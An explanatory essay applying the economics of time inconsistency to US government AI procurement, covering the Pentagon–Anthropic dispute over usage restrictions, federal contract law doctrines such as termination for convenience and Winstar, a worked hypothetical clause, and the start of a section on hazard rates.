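# Time inconsistency in government AI procurement and safety agreements

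## What time inconsistency is and how governments make deals with AI labs

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

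AI labs and governments now make many deals that include *safety conditions*, which are agreed limits, pre-release tests, outside audits or accident-reporting duties meant to reduce harm. One such condition is a *usage restriction*, in which a lab forbids certain uses of its model. When a government accepts a safety condition, it makes a promise about its own later behaviour, and the lab acts on that promise. Anthropic, for instance, built Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national security customers, and went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. Once a lab has done such things, the government already has much of what it wanted in return for its promise. Economists call the resulting problem *time inconsistency*, in which a promise that is best for its maker when it is made stops being best once the other side has relied on it.

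### The argument of 1977

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave time inconsistency its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They criticized the use of optimal control theory for planning, in which the policymaker looks at the state of the economy at each date and picks the best action from there. They argued that this method suits a system that responds only to what has already happened to it, but fails with people because what they do today depends partly on what they expect the government to do tomorrow.

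Patents are one of Kydland and Prescott's examples. A government wants inventors to spend money on research, so it promises each successful inventor some years of monopoly. Once the invention exists, the money has been spent and the monopoly only keeps prices up. At that point, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy the invention. But if inventors expect the government to reason this way, they won't do the research. Kydland and Prescott pointed out that hardly anyone proposes running patent policy like this. People instead ask how long a patent should last, which means comparing whole rules rather than picking the best action at each date.

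Time inconsistency can arise even when politicians are honest and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should follow rules, but not because they are "stupid or evil". In their model, the government cares about the same things as its citizens, looks as far ahead as it likes and never changes its mind about what is good. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explaining the pair's economics prize in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), adds that the result does not depend on unforeseen events either.

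The mathematics fits in one line. Suppose there are two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, private people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond, and x₁ depends on the policy they expect in period 2. A government that could bind itself in advance would choose π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

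The first two terms are the policy's effects once it is in place. The remaining terms are the effects of people expecting the policy, which work through their earlier decisions, x₁. A government that waits until period 2 can no longer change x₁, so it sets only the sum of the first two terms to zero. It chooses the same policy as a government that planned in advance only if people's early decisions don't respond to the later policy, or if a change in those decisions would make no difference to society.

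In AI procurement, the neglected factor is the lab's willingness to build for the government at all, which varies by lab. Labs train general-purpose models mostly for private customers and would do so anyway, so the argument applies most strongly to what they do specially for the state, such as building separate models, obtaining clearances, and assigning engineers to one customer. The patent analogy is therefore loose, because a lab that loses a condition of its government deal still has its other business, whereas an inventor without a patent may have nothing.

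A government can suffer from being distrusted before it breaks any promise. The Academy illustrates this with a tax on savings. Once people have saved, a heavy tax can't discourage the saving they have already done, so a government with large enough bills will take all the savings. People expect this and save nothing, so the government has to raise the whole sum from wages, at a higher rate than it would otherwise have needed. Everyone is worse off than if the government had been able to bind itself to a promise not to take the savings. Similarly, a lab that expects to lose a safety condition later can charge more at the start, decline the deal, or build the limit into the software instead of the contract.

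### New presidents, new officials and changes of mind

Kydland and Prescott model the government as a single decision-maker with fixed goals. In real governments the officials change, and a safety condition can fail in more than one way.

One is *administration turnover*, when a new president or party takes power with different aims. Strictly speaking, this differs from the problem Kydland and Prescott described in 1977. The Academy distinguishes their case, in which preferences stay the same and the situation changes, from cases in which preferences themselves change over time, which economists had studied since the 1950s. The distinction matters for the remedy, though it may seem academic to a lab holding a broken promise. Kydland and Prescott also observed that a change of administration immediately affects what people expect of future policy. A lab can therefore start discounting a promise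 before an election, while the government that made it still means to keep it.

*Leadership churn* is less visible, because ministers, agency heads and program officials leave while the same administration stays in power. Their replacements did not negotiate the condition, may not know why it is there, and get no credit for honouring it.

*Policy reversal* means undoing an earlier policy, whether or not the people in office have changed. A reversal by the same people is closest to the 1977 argument. The opening case fits that description, at least among top officials. Donald Trump was president and Pete Hegseth was Secretary of Defense both when the Pentagon signed with Anthropic and when it asked for the restrictions to be removed.

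The officials who make a promise can also be deterred from breaking it, because they will still be in office when the consequences come and other companies react. A successor is harder to deter, because they get the full benefit of dropping the condition and can blame their predecessor for agreeing to it.

### When a government keeps a condition

A rough test needs four quantities. Let G be what the government gains by dropping a condition, C the compensation it would owe, R the cost of replacing the supplier, and L the damage to its reputation. The government keeps the condition if

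G < C + R + L.

Suppose a government would gain 30, in any unit, by dropping a condition, but would lose 5 in compensation, 15 in replacement costs and 5 in reputation. The losses total 25, so it drops the condition. If the replacement cost rises to 25, perhaps because the model is now built into software that staff use every day, the losses total 35 and the government keeps the condition. If a new leader then values unrestricted use at 50, the government drops the condition even though the contract and the supplier haven't changed.

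Compensation is usually the weakest of the three protections in the United States because of a rule called *termination for convenience*. Under this rule, the government can generally end a contract even when the contractor is not at fault, and it pays for work done but not for lost future profit.

Replacement cost depends on the competition. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, notes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the Pentagon gave agreements of up to $200 million each to four labs in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Replacing a supplier costs a buyer less when it already has three others. The cost also matters only if the supplier is willing and able to leave. In February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel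 it to provide its services without the restrictions. If a government can do that, or if the lab would rather give way than lose the business, then R drops out of the sum and the government's dependence on the lab gives no protection. That dependence may even make compulsion more attractive.

After 1977, economists looked to reputation as a remedy. The Academy describes models in which policymakers resist the temptation to let inflation rise because keeping it low shapes what people expect of them later. This works only if policymakers will face similar decisions again and people are free to react to what they did. If the government breaks a promise to one AI lab, rivals competing hard for government work may take that lab's contract rather than punish the government. Tillipman makes the related point about the Anthropic dispute that if companies are punished for bargaining hard, others have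 strong incentives to accept whatever terms the government wants.

The test treats the government as a single decision-maker with a single budget, which is probably its largest simplification. The official who gains from dropping a condition often doesn't bear the consequences. Compensation comes out of public funds, and a damaged reputation may hurt another official's negotiations five years later. Governments will therefore drop conditions somewhat more often than the test predicts.

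No amount of compensation deters a breach that the vendor cannot detect, because all three costs (C, R and L) arise only if the vendor finds out. A government that leaves a condition in the contract and secretly breaches it faces none of them, so any gain at all is enough to justify the breach. With Claude Gov, for example, Anthropic would have had trouble detecting a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the military usage policy to be "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. The software kept risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. None of this is evidence that the Pentagon broke the limits.

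The vendor may not detect every breach. If p is the chance that it detects a breach, the government keeps the condition when G < p(C + R + L). With a gain of 30 and costs of 35, p has to exceed 30/35, or about 86 percent. If p is 50 percent, the expected cost is 17.5, so the government would break a condition it would keep if detection were certain. A log that the vendor can read, or an auditor with access, can then do more to make the government keep the condition than a larger compensation clause.

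### The instruments, and who can change them

The legal form of a promise determines much of what the government would owe for breaking it. It also determines who has the power to change the promise, and therefore whose gain from changing it matters. Seven forms come up repeatedly in dealings between the US government and AI labs.

| Instrument | What it is | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|
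| FAR contract | A purchase under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal buying | Both sides by agreement; the government alone can terminate for convenience and order some changes |
| Other transaction agreement | An agreement outside the FAR, often for a prototype | Both sides by agreement, or one side alone where the text gives it that right |
| Purchase through an integrator | The government buys another company's product with the lab's model inside | The government and the integrator for one contract, the integrator and the lab for the other |
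| Executive order | A president's instruction to federal agencies | The president in office |
| Agency memo | A department head's instruction to staff | That head, a successor or the president |
| Voluntary commitment | A company's public promise to a government, with no legal penalty | The company |
| Statute | An act of Congress | Congress, with the president's signature or by two-thirds of both houses |

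A FAR contract comes with standard clauses and a process for disputes. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that in a disagreement, the contractor usually has to keep working and pursue a claim afterwards under the Contract Disputes Act, and a successful claim normally brings money. An official quite low in the hierarchy can end the contract. Under *Part 5849*, a section of one defense purchasing supplement, a contracting officer may terminate for convenience within the limits of their authority.

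A usage restriction can enter a FAR contract in several ways. When an agency buys a commercial product under Part 12, it starts from the vendor's ordinary terms, including the acceptable-use policy. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the vendor must agree and may want more money. If the AI is an add-on to software the agency already licenses, such as Microsoft Copilot, the older licence's terms govern it. An agency that orders through the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, gets the terms the GSA negotiated and has little power to change them. Only Part 15, the route for fully negotiated purchases, gives an agency wide room to write its own terms, and Tillipman remarks in Washington Technology that agencies often avoid it for AI because it is slow. A restriction can therefore bind the government without anyone there having decided to accept it, and an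 official who comes across it later may think it was imposed, even though the lab considers it a promise.

*Other transaction agreements* are a flexible way for agencies to make deals. Congress first gave NASA the power to use them in 1958. The Pentagon now uses them under two statutes, one for research and one for prototypes, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*. A successful prototype can go into production without a new competition. The 2025 awards to the four labs were agreements of this type. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026), a training course by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lists the Contract Disputes Act and the FAR's clauses on termination and changes among the rules that do not apply to them. No body of commercial law fills gaps in these agreements as it does in private contracts.

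The parties' rights therefore depend almost entirely on what the agreement says. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) advises officials to consider whether the government should be able to change terms without the company's consent and, if so, whether the company should be compensated. It also advises them to write down who may terminate, when, and how to calculate any payment, and it warns that termination by one side does not necessarily entitle the other to compensation for its efforts. A lab with strong bargaining power can negotiate better protection than a FAR contract would give, but if the agreement doesn't cover changes and termination, the lab may have no agreed procedure to invoke when the Pentagon changes its mind.

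Many labs sell to the government through another company. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In such a purchase, the intermediary, or integrator, holds the government contract and wants to keep the government as a customer. The lab's restrictions are in a separate agreement between the lab and the integrator. For example, Anthropic's partners, the companies running the platforms, agreed to its military usage policy. Tillipman notes that the rights may be spread over several layers, so the lab's own agreement with the government does not fully determine how its model is used in the field.

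Executive orders and agency memos tell officials what to ask for when they negotiate contracts, but don't by themselves change contracts already signed. One signature is enough to issue or withdraw either. Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the vendor. Such instructions can also change the type of agreement officials use for a purchase. MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions* reports that a memo of 6 March 2025 made other transactions a default for buying software under one of the Pentagon's main purchasing tracks. An executive order the following month called for a general preference for them across defense buying, according to a briefing by the lawyers' association ACC (2025). A lab's next agreement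 may therefore lack standard protections it had counted on, even though its current one hasn't changed.

In a voluntary commitment, the company makes the promise to the government, and may later find it inconvenient to keep. The government cannot sue if the company breaks it, but it can complain or make things harder for the company elsewhere. A government that has lost interest in the subject will do neither, so the company's loss from breaking the promise, L, is then close to zero.

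A statute is the hardest of the seven to undo, and it is roughly what Kydland and Prescott recommended. They wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and institutions that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress legislate tax and monetary rules that took effect only after two years. A statute also binds agencies and companies that signed nothing, whereas a contract, as Tillipman stresses, binds only its parties. But statutes are rigid. The Academy points out that a rule simple enough to be credible may work so badly when something unforeseen happens that discretion would have been better, and AI models change faster than most things Congress legislates about. Economists who faced this trade-off over inflation came to favour delegation, in which the legislature sets the goal and an independent central bank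 makes the daily decisions. The bank is run by someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does and is therefore less tempted to let it rise.

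## Government promises in the courts, 1875 to 2025

When the US government abandons a contract, courts often make it pay something but hardly ever make it do what it promised. The sum depends largely on whether the contract gave the government a right to end it. Without that right, ending a contract with a company that has done nothing wrong is a breach, and the company can claim the profit it expected to make, as Beauregard explains in *Termination for Convenience as Breach of a Government Contract*. Over the past century and a half, the government has given itself that right in nearly all of its procurement contracts.

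### Termination for convenience

The government's right to stop work it has ordered grew out of the ending of wars. During the Civil War, the Navy ordered machinery for warships from the Corliss Steam-Engine Company. The machinery was still unfinished when the war ended, and the Navy stopped the work in 1869. The company offered either to keep the machinery and accept $150,000, or to deliver it unfinished for $259,068. The Navy chose delivery and gave the company a certificate for the amount due, because Congress had not yet appropriated enough to pay in full. The government later disputed the settlement in court. In *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Company*, from the term that began in October 1875, the Supreme Court held that a secretary who can order warships must also be able to stop work on them, because ships take years to build and better engines and guns appear in the meantime.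 The company won because the settlement bound both sides, but lawyers now cite the case mainly for the Navy's power to stop work.

Agencies later turned this power into a standard clause. The Federal Circuit's *Krygoski Construction Company, Inc. v. the United States* (1996) traces its history. The government terminated contracts in large numbers after the First World War, and Congress set rules for settling them in 1919 and again in 1944. Civilian purchasing rules made the clause optional in 1964 and compulsory in most procurement contracts by 1967, so its use was no longer tied to war. GAO, Congress's audit office, has written that the power "rests like a mantle over all the other contractual provisions". The current clause for fixed-price work, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), lets a contracting officer end all or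 part of a contract if the officer decides that doing so is in the government's interest.

A contractor can't avoid a required termination clause by having it left out of the contract. In 1958 the Army shut down Fort Polk in Louisiana while a contractor was building 2,000 homes there for military personnel. The contract had no termination clause, and the resulting claims came to $5,156,144.50, according to the Court of Claims' *G. L. Christian and Associates v. The United States* (1963). Because a Defense Department regulation required the clause in construction contracts of this kind, the court treated the contract as if it included one and refused to award the profits that the contractor and its subcontractors had expected but not earned.

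The contractor asked for a rehearing, arguing that only a statute could add terms to a contract in this way. The Court of Claims replied that a valid regulation has the force of law, and that otherwise junior officials could undo their superiors' policy through carelessness or by agreement with a contractor. The Secretary of Defense could have omitted the clause from housing contracts, and the regulations had a procedure for granting such exceptions, but the contractor had no proof that anyone had used it.

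Under the *Christian doctrine*, as currently stated in the Federal Circuit's *JKB Solutions and Services, LLC v. United States* (2021), a court can read a missing clause into a government contract if the clause is mandatory and expresses a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy. A lab that persuades a contracting officer to delete the termination clause has therefore probably gained nothing, unless somebody with the authority to make an exception has approved the deletion.

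### What the contractor is paid

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Additional Principles for Fixed-Price Contracts Terminated for Convenience* (2026), the settlement after a termination for convenience should cover the work done and preparations for the rest, with a reasonable allowance for profit. A related clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2009) gives the formula: the cost of the work before termination, the cost of settling with subcontractors, and a fair profit on the work.

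Suppose a lab agrees to build a custom system for $10 million, expecting to spend $8 million and keep $2 million as profit. The agency terminates the contract when the lab has spent $3 million and been paid nothing. The settlement covers that spending plus profit at the same rate, for a total of about $3.75 million. If the termination were a breach, the lab could claim $5 million, which is its spending plus the whole $2 million of profit. The clause saves the government $1.25 million, and it would have saved more if the agency had terminated earlier.

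The clause takes lost profit out of C, the compensation in the test G < C + R + L. Most of what remains is money the government would have owed for the work anyway, so it does little to discourage the government from leaving.

A decent argument for the clause is that, without it, taxpayers would have had to buy engines for a war that was over, or pay a builder its full profit on homes at a closed base. But the clause also covers other cases, and courts have had trouble setting its limits.

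### The limit that courts tried and then narrowed

The most serious attempt to limit the clause came from a dispute over gopher control. In 1973 a company called Soledad won a contract to maintain the grounds of six Navy housing projects around San Diego. The contract's twelve items included pest control at $500 a call. Soledad set that price high because the wording was open-ended and could have covered expensive jobs. The Navy needed only gopher control, so it gave the work to a competing bidder that had quoted less. Soledad offered to do it for $35 a call but received no calls, and it later went bankrupt.

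The Navy diverted pest control work from its contractor without terminating the contract. A contract appeals board reasoned that the Navy could have terminated the work, and treated the diversion as if it had. Since the Navy had ordered no pest control, the board decided that it owed nothing. This is *constructive termination*, in which the government uses the termination clause after the fact to excuse what would otherwise be a breach. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Court of Claims held that the Navy had broken the contract. The court relied on a basic rule of contract law that a party hasn't really promised anything if it can escape all of its obligations whenever it likes. Several of the judges went further and would have allowed termination only if circumstances had changed after the contract was signed.

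That broader test lasted fourteen years. In 1985 the Army Corps of Engineers hired Krygoski Construction for $414,696 to demolish an abandoned airfield and missile site in Michigan. Krygoski then found asbestos in the floor tiles, which the Corps estimated would add about $320,000 to the cost. The Corps had a policy of seeking new bids when a change was this large, so it terminated the contract. Krygoski bid $1.2 million in the new competition and came sixth. The winner bid $443,200 and eventually received $542,861.60. The Corps's estimate had been badly wrong, as the winner removed only about 9,000 square feet of tile rather than 36,000. A trial judge applied the broader *Torncello* test and awarded Krygoski $1,456,851, including lost profits.

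The Federal Circuit reversed the award. It held that a termination is a breach only if the official acted in bad faith or abused their discretion, and it read *Torncello* as applying when the government signs a contract it never intends to honour. Contractors rarely prove bad faith, because courts start by presuming that officials act honestly. In 2021 the Federal Circuit still asked for "well-nigh irrefragable proof" of a specific intent to injure the contractor.

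This standard is poorly suited to time inconsistency. A contractor may be able to hold the government liable by proving that the government never meant to keep its promise, but a government that made the promise sincerely and later found it inconvenient is usually free to end the contract. Kydland and Prescott described this second case. The judges in *Krygoski* doubted that the problem would arise often, because they thought an official with an adequate contractor has no reason to look for another and that changing a contract is easier than ending it. This seems right for demolition work, but it is less convincing when the official's superiors object to the contractor's terms and want a supplier that does not require them.

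The court in *Krygoski* also gave ending a contract merely to get a better bargain elsewhere as an example of bad faith, and this limit has some force. In *Sigal*, a case reported by the law firm Holland & Knight (2010), the General Services Administration had done this and was found in breach. The firm called the decision "both surprising and significant", which suggests that contractors seldom win on this ground.

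Contractors sometimes win because the government used the wrong contract clause. JKB Solutions agreed to teach up to fourteen Army courses a year, but the Army taught some of them with its own staff and paid only for those JKB taught. A lower court excused the Army under the doctrine of constructive termination, treating its conduct as if it had used the contract's termination clause. The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside because the clause was meant for commercial products and the contract was for services. But it left the lower court free to consider whether the right clause applied under the Christian doctrine, which reads certain required clauses into government contracts that omit them.

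### When the government changes the law

A government can also break a promise by making law, which private companies can't do. In December 1919 a New York buyer named Horowitz bid for surplus Army silk, and an official agreed that the government would ship it within a day or two of receiving instructions. Another part of the government, the Railroad Administration, then banned silk from rail freight. The price fell while the silk was stuck in Washington, and Horowitz lost $10,811.84. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court denied him compensation. It held that the government isn't liable as a contractor for what it does as a sovereign, so long as the act is "public and general", a rule now called the *sovereign acts doctrine*. The doctrine is supposed to put the government in the position of a private seller, who wouldn't have had to pay for a delay caused by a railway embargo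 either.

Under the related *unmistakability doctrine*, a court won't read a contract as giving up a sovereign power unless it does so unmistakably. The modern wording comes from a 1986 case about Social Security. States had signed agreements to enrol their employees, with a right to withdraw them later, and Congress then abolished that right. The Supreme Court found no promise in the agreements that the law would stay the same.

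Together, the two doctrines could have let the government escape almost any promise by passing a law. The Supreme Court faced that possibility in 1996, in a set of cases about failed savings banks.

### United States v. Winstar

In the early 1980s, American savings banks, or thrifts, were paying high interest to depositors while collecting low interest on old mortgages. About 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured their deposits, but by 1985 it had only $4.55 billion, and closing every insolvent thrift would have cost an estimated $15.8 billion. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised the FSLIC, therefore encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. More than 300 such mergers took place between 1980 and 1986, compared with 48 liquidations, according to the Supreme Court's *United States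 v. Winstar Corp.* (1996).

A buyer had little reason to take on a bank that owed more than it owned. Regulators couldn't afford to cover the shortfall in cash, so they offered favourable accounting instead, which the Supreme Court described as a "cash substitute". When one company buys another for more than its identifiable assets are worth, accountants record the excess as an asset called *goodwill*. In these mergers, the goodwill was the failed bank's shortfall. Regulators let the buyer count it towards the capital that every thrift had to hold, and write it off over as long as 40 years. The buyer could book gains on the failed bank's mortgages over about seven years, so it appeared more profitable than it was.

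Of the three plaintiffs, the thrift Glendale took the biggest risk. It had a net worth of $277 million in 1981, when it agreed to absorb a Florida thrift whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the right to count goodwill, Glendale would have become insolvent by about $460 million on merging. Investors formed the second plaintiff, Winstar, to buy a failing Minnesota thrift. They contributed $2.8 million, FSLIC contributed $5.6 million, and the investors got 35 years to write off the goodwill. The third plaintiff, Statesman, made a similar deal in 1988.

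By then FSLIC was insolvent by more than $50 billion. In 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which abolished FSLIC and required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3 percent of their assets. Goodwill no longer counted toward that capital, apart from a temporary allowance that ended by 1995. More than 500 thrifts reported failing at least one of the new capital requirements. Regulators seized and liquidated the Winstar and Statesman thrifts, while Glendale survived by raising a lot of private capital.

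Congress had good reasons to change the rules. Goodwill is worthless when a bank fails, and letting banks count it as capital had hidden how weak they were. *Winstar* is a useful case for thinking about AI because the later policy was arguably better than the promise. The companies asked the Court to decide who should pay for the reform, not to stop it.

The government first argued that it hadn't promised anything. Glendale's merger agreement didn't mention goodwill, and the government said the documents that did were statements of its policy at the time. But the agreement incorporated the Board's resolutions and letters from the same date, and these led to a memorandum allowing the accounting treatment. The Supreme Court also thought that, without a commitment, it would have been irrational for Glendale to stake its existence on a policy that regulators often changed.

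Seven justices ruled against the government, but they didn't agree on why. Justice Souter, writing for four of them, read the contracts as allocating risk, with Congress free to change the capital rules and the government agreeing to bear the cost if it did. He reasoned that paying damages wouldn't stop Congress from legislating, so the contracts didn't surrender sovereign power and didn't need unmistakable terms. He added that a government unable to make such promises would find it harder to make contracts at all. This argument is close to Kydland and Prescott's case for binding rules.

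Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Kennedy and Thomas, thought Souter's distinction didn't work, because almost any contract about the future makes one side pay if it fails to perform and so could be called an allocation of risk. Scalia would have applied the unmistakability doctrine and found that the government had promised clearly enough. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Ginsburg dissented. The Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* notes that the seven-member majority needed three separate opinions to reject the government's defences.

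The justices were also divided on the sovereign acts doctrine. Souter and two others wrote that a law isn't "public and general" if a substantial effect is to free the government from its own bad bargains. Justice O'Connor didn't join that part, but she agreed with their narrower argument that, even if the 1989 act was general, a change in the law doesn't excuse the government from a contract that settles who pays for such a change. The narrower argument is safer for a company to rely on, but it requires a contract that deals with legal change directly, and most contracts don't.

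After winning on liability, the thrifts still had to prove their damages. A trial court awarded Glendale about $909 million in 1999, but the Federal Circuit threw out the calculation, and Glendale's final award was about $381 million in 2004, 15 years after the act and 23 years after the merger. California Federal, another thrift with the same kind of promise, recovered only about $23 million because it couldn't prove lost profits. None of this affected the officials who had made the promises. The Justice Department's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* concluded in 1998 that awards in cases where FSLIC had signed the agreement counted as liabilities of FSLIC, which Congress had abolished nine years earlier.

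### Oil leases and health insurers

Later cases confirmed that the government can owe large sums after changing the law. In 1981 Mobil and Marathon paid it about $156 million for leases to look for oil off North Carolina. A 1990 statute then barred the Interior Department from approving their exploration plan for at least 13 months, although the government had promised in the leases to decide under the rules in force when they were signed. In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the government had to return the money. The companies didn't have to show that they would have found oil or received the other permits they needed. Recovering an advance payment from the government is much easier than proving lost profit, but AI labs are usually in the opposite position because the government pays them.

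*Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) concerned a promise in a statute. The Affordable Care Act provided that the government "shall pay" part of the losses of insurers who sold policies on its new exchanges from 2014 to 2016. Congress later attached conditions to spending bills that blocked the main source of money for these payments, leaving insurers more than $12 billion short. The Supreme Court, again by eight to one, held that the government still owed the money because Congress had never repealed the promise. The insurers had priced policies for people whose health costs they couldn't predict, partly because the government had agreed to share the losses, so the case closely resembles the 1977 model.

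The government's promise in both cases was about money or a permit worth money. The same is true of the long-running damages litigation over nuclear waste that the Energy Department failed to collect. A court can put a value on such promises, but it has far more difficulty valuing a promise not to use a product in a certain way.

### Why the remedy is money

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave consent for contract claims in the Tucker Act of 1887, which now sends nearly all large ones to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages, but it can order officials to act or stop acting only in a few narrow situations, such as challenges to how an agency awarded a contract. Ordinary federal courts can issue orders against agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but not when another law that consents to suit rules out the order requested. The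 government argues that the Tucker Act rules out such orders in contract cases.

The Supreme Court largely accepted this argument in April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*. The Education Department had cancelled teacher-training grants, and a judge in Massachusetts had temporarily ordered it to keep paying recipients in eight states. The Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. It thought the judge probably lacked the power to enforce what amounted to a contractual duty to pay money, and that the claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, where the recipients could recover later if they had been wronged. This was an emergency order with brief reasoning, but the Court followed it in August 2025 in a dispute over cancelled medical research grants. It sent the challenges to the terminations to the Court of Federal Claims but let an ordinary court review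 the policy guidance behind them.

That division gives companies a way around the contract rules. An ordinary court can order an official to stop breaking a statute or violating the Constitution, and Anthropic brought this kind of claim in 2026. A company that claims only breach of contract has to wait for money instead.

For most procurement contracts, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 requires a company to submit its claim to the contracting officer before suing. That officer may be the person who caused the dispute. If the officer rejects the claim, the company has 90 days to appeal to an agency board or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. In the meantime, the standard disputes clause requires the company to keep working. A sufficiently serious breach by the government may release the company from this duty, but a company that stops work over a breach that wasn't serious enough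 is in default and may have to pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement.

These rules make sense for construction contracts. If the government wrongly orders a builder to use a more expensive concrete mix, the builder pours it, keeps the receipts and recovers the difference later, losing only time. When the government breaks a usage restriction, the harm is the use itself, and Tillipman points out that a ruling would arrive months or years after it. Damages are also meant to replace money a company has lost, but a lab whose model the government misuses may have received every payment on time.

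A company can win a claim against the government for violating a software license and still recover little. The German company Bitmanagement let the Navy install its 3D graphics program on the condition that the Navy track and limit how many people used it at once. The Navy copied the program onto more than 400,000 computers without the tracking. The Federal Circuit ruled in 2021 that this infringed Bitmanagement's copyright, but the trial court awarded the company only $154,400, based on how many people had probably used the program. Bitmanagement couldn't have used copyright law to stop the Navy either, because Congress has limited copyright owners to compensation when the government infringes.

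### Disputes under other transaction agreements

Because other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, the parties must agree on their own dispute procedure. They can copy the Act's procedure, as Tillipman notes, or choose a panel of executives, mediation or a deadline for a decision. A lab may also negotiate permission to suspend its service during a dispute, which the standard FAR clause doesn't provide.

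The government's right to end an other transaction early is also less secure. The Federal Circuit has held that an official can terminate for convenience only if the contract has a clause that applies, and that ordinary contract law otherwise limits the government as it limits a private company. The Christian doctrine reads missing clauses into contracts where regulations require them, but the FAR doesn't govern other transactions. If an agreement has no termination clause, ending it early is probably a breach that makes the government liable for lost profits. But officials are likely to ask for the clause, and few labs will be able to refuse.

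It is less certain where a lab would sue. An other transaction in which both sides exchange promises looks like a contract under the Tucker Act, so a lab should be able to bring a claim for damages in the Court of Federal Claims. But most of the litigation so far has involved companies that lost a competition for an agreement, and judges have disagreed about which of those cases they can hear. Courts have rarely ruled on what happens when the government breaks a signed agreement.

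### An invented clause

Suppose a lab sells a federal agency access to its model for three years at $20 million a year, and expects $4 million of each year's payment to be profit. The contract is an ordinary commercial purchase under the FAR. One clause reads, "The agency will not use the model to track individuals with location data bought from brokers." A year later, a new agency head wants to use the model this way.

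The agency's easiest course is to end the contract. The lab keeps the $20 million it has earned and can claim reasonable costs resulting from the termination. To recover any of the $8 million in profit it expected from the next two years, it would have to prove bad faith, for instance with messages showing that officials had planned from the start to ignore the clause. The lab might argue that switching to a rival without the restriction is just a way to get a better bargain, which *Krygoski* forbids. But the existing cases are about price, and a court could well accept that an agency has a legitimate interest in a less restricted tool.

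Suppose instead that the agency keeps the contract and starts tracking people. This is a breach. If the lab finds out, it can file a claim with the contracting officer, but it has to keep the model running or risk being in default. It can't get an order to stop the tracking based on the contract alone. Its damages might be close to zero, because the agency is still paying in full. It could claim for lost customers, but it would have to prove that they left because of the tracking and that both sides could have foreseen this. The people tracked might have their own claims under privacy law or the Constitution, but they aren't parties to the contract.

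Suppose Congress requires every agency to use AI on all the data it can lawfully buy. Such a law looks public and general, so the government would probably have a defence under *Horowitz*. The clause doesn't mention changes in the law, and a court would hesitate to read it as a promise that Congress wouldn't change the law. A sentence modelled on *Winstar* would improve the lab's position: "If a later law requires this use, the agency will bear the lab's resulting losses, including lost profit." The law would still override the restriction, but the lab would have a claim for money. A department-wide memo ordering officials to remove such clauses would give the agency a weaker defence, because the memo's main purpose would be to change the government's own contracts.

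A new purchasing regulation could do more damage than the memo. If it required every AI contract to permit any lawful use, courts might apply the Christian doctrine to read that permission into later contracts, even where a contracting officer had agreed to leave it out. The lab could respond that a rule only a few months old isn't deeply ingrained in procurement policy. It would have a stronger argument for protecting its existing contract, because the regulation in *Christian* was already in force when the parties signed.

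Under an other transaction agreement, the lab could address these problems by asking for a fixed payment for each breach, a ruling within 30 days, and a right to suspend access in the meantime. The fixed payment would spare the lab from proving a loss, but the agreement would need to cap the total because federal law stops officials from promising money that Congress hasn't provided. The right to suspend access is probably worth more than the payment, because a lab that runs the model on its own servers and can see how the agency uses it could stop the tracking without waiting for a court.

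## Studies of policy reversal and official turnover, 1977 to 2021

Courts leave the US government largely free to abandon a promise as long as it pays compensation. To find out how often governments do this, political scientists and economists have tracked executive orders, agencies, laws and contracts from creation to end. Usage restrictions in AI contracts are too new to study this way, so the older records serve as proxies, some better than others.

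### The hazard rate

Many of these studies measure durability with a *hazard rate*, the chance that something ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. Suppose a safety condition has a 15 percent chance of ending each year. Its chance of surviving one year is 85 percent, and its chance of surviving two is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent. Its chance of lasting a four-year presidential term is about 52 percent, and its chance of lasting two terms is about 27 percent.

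Researchers usually treat time as continuous and define the hazard at age t as

h(t) = lim (Δt → 0) Pr(ends between t and t + Δt | still alive at t) / Δt.

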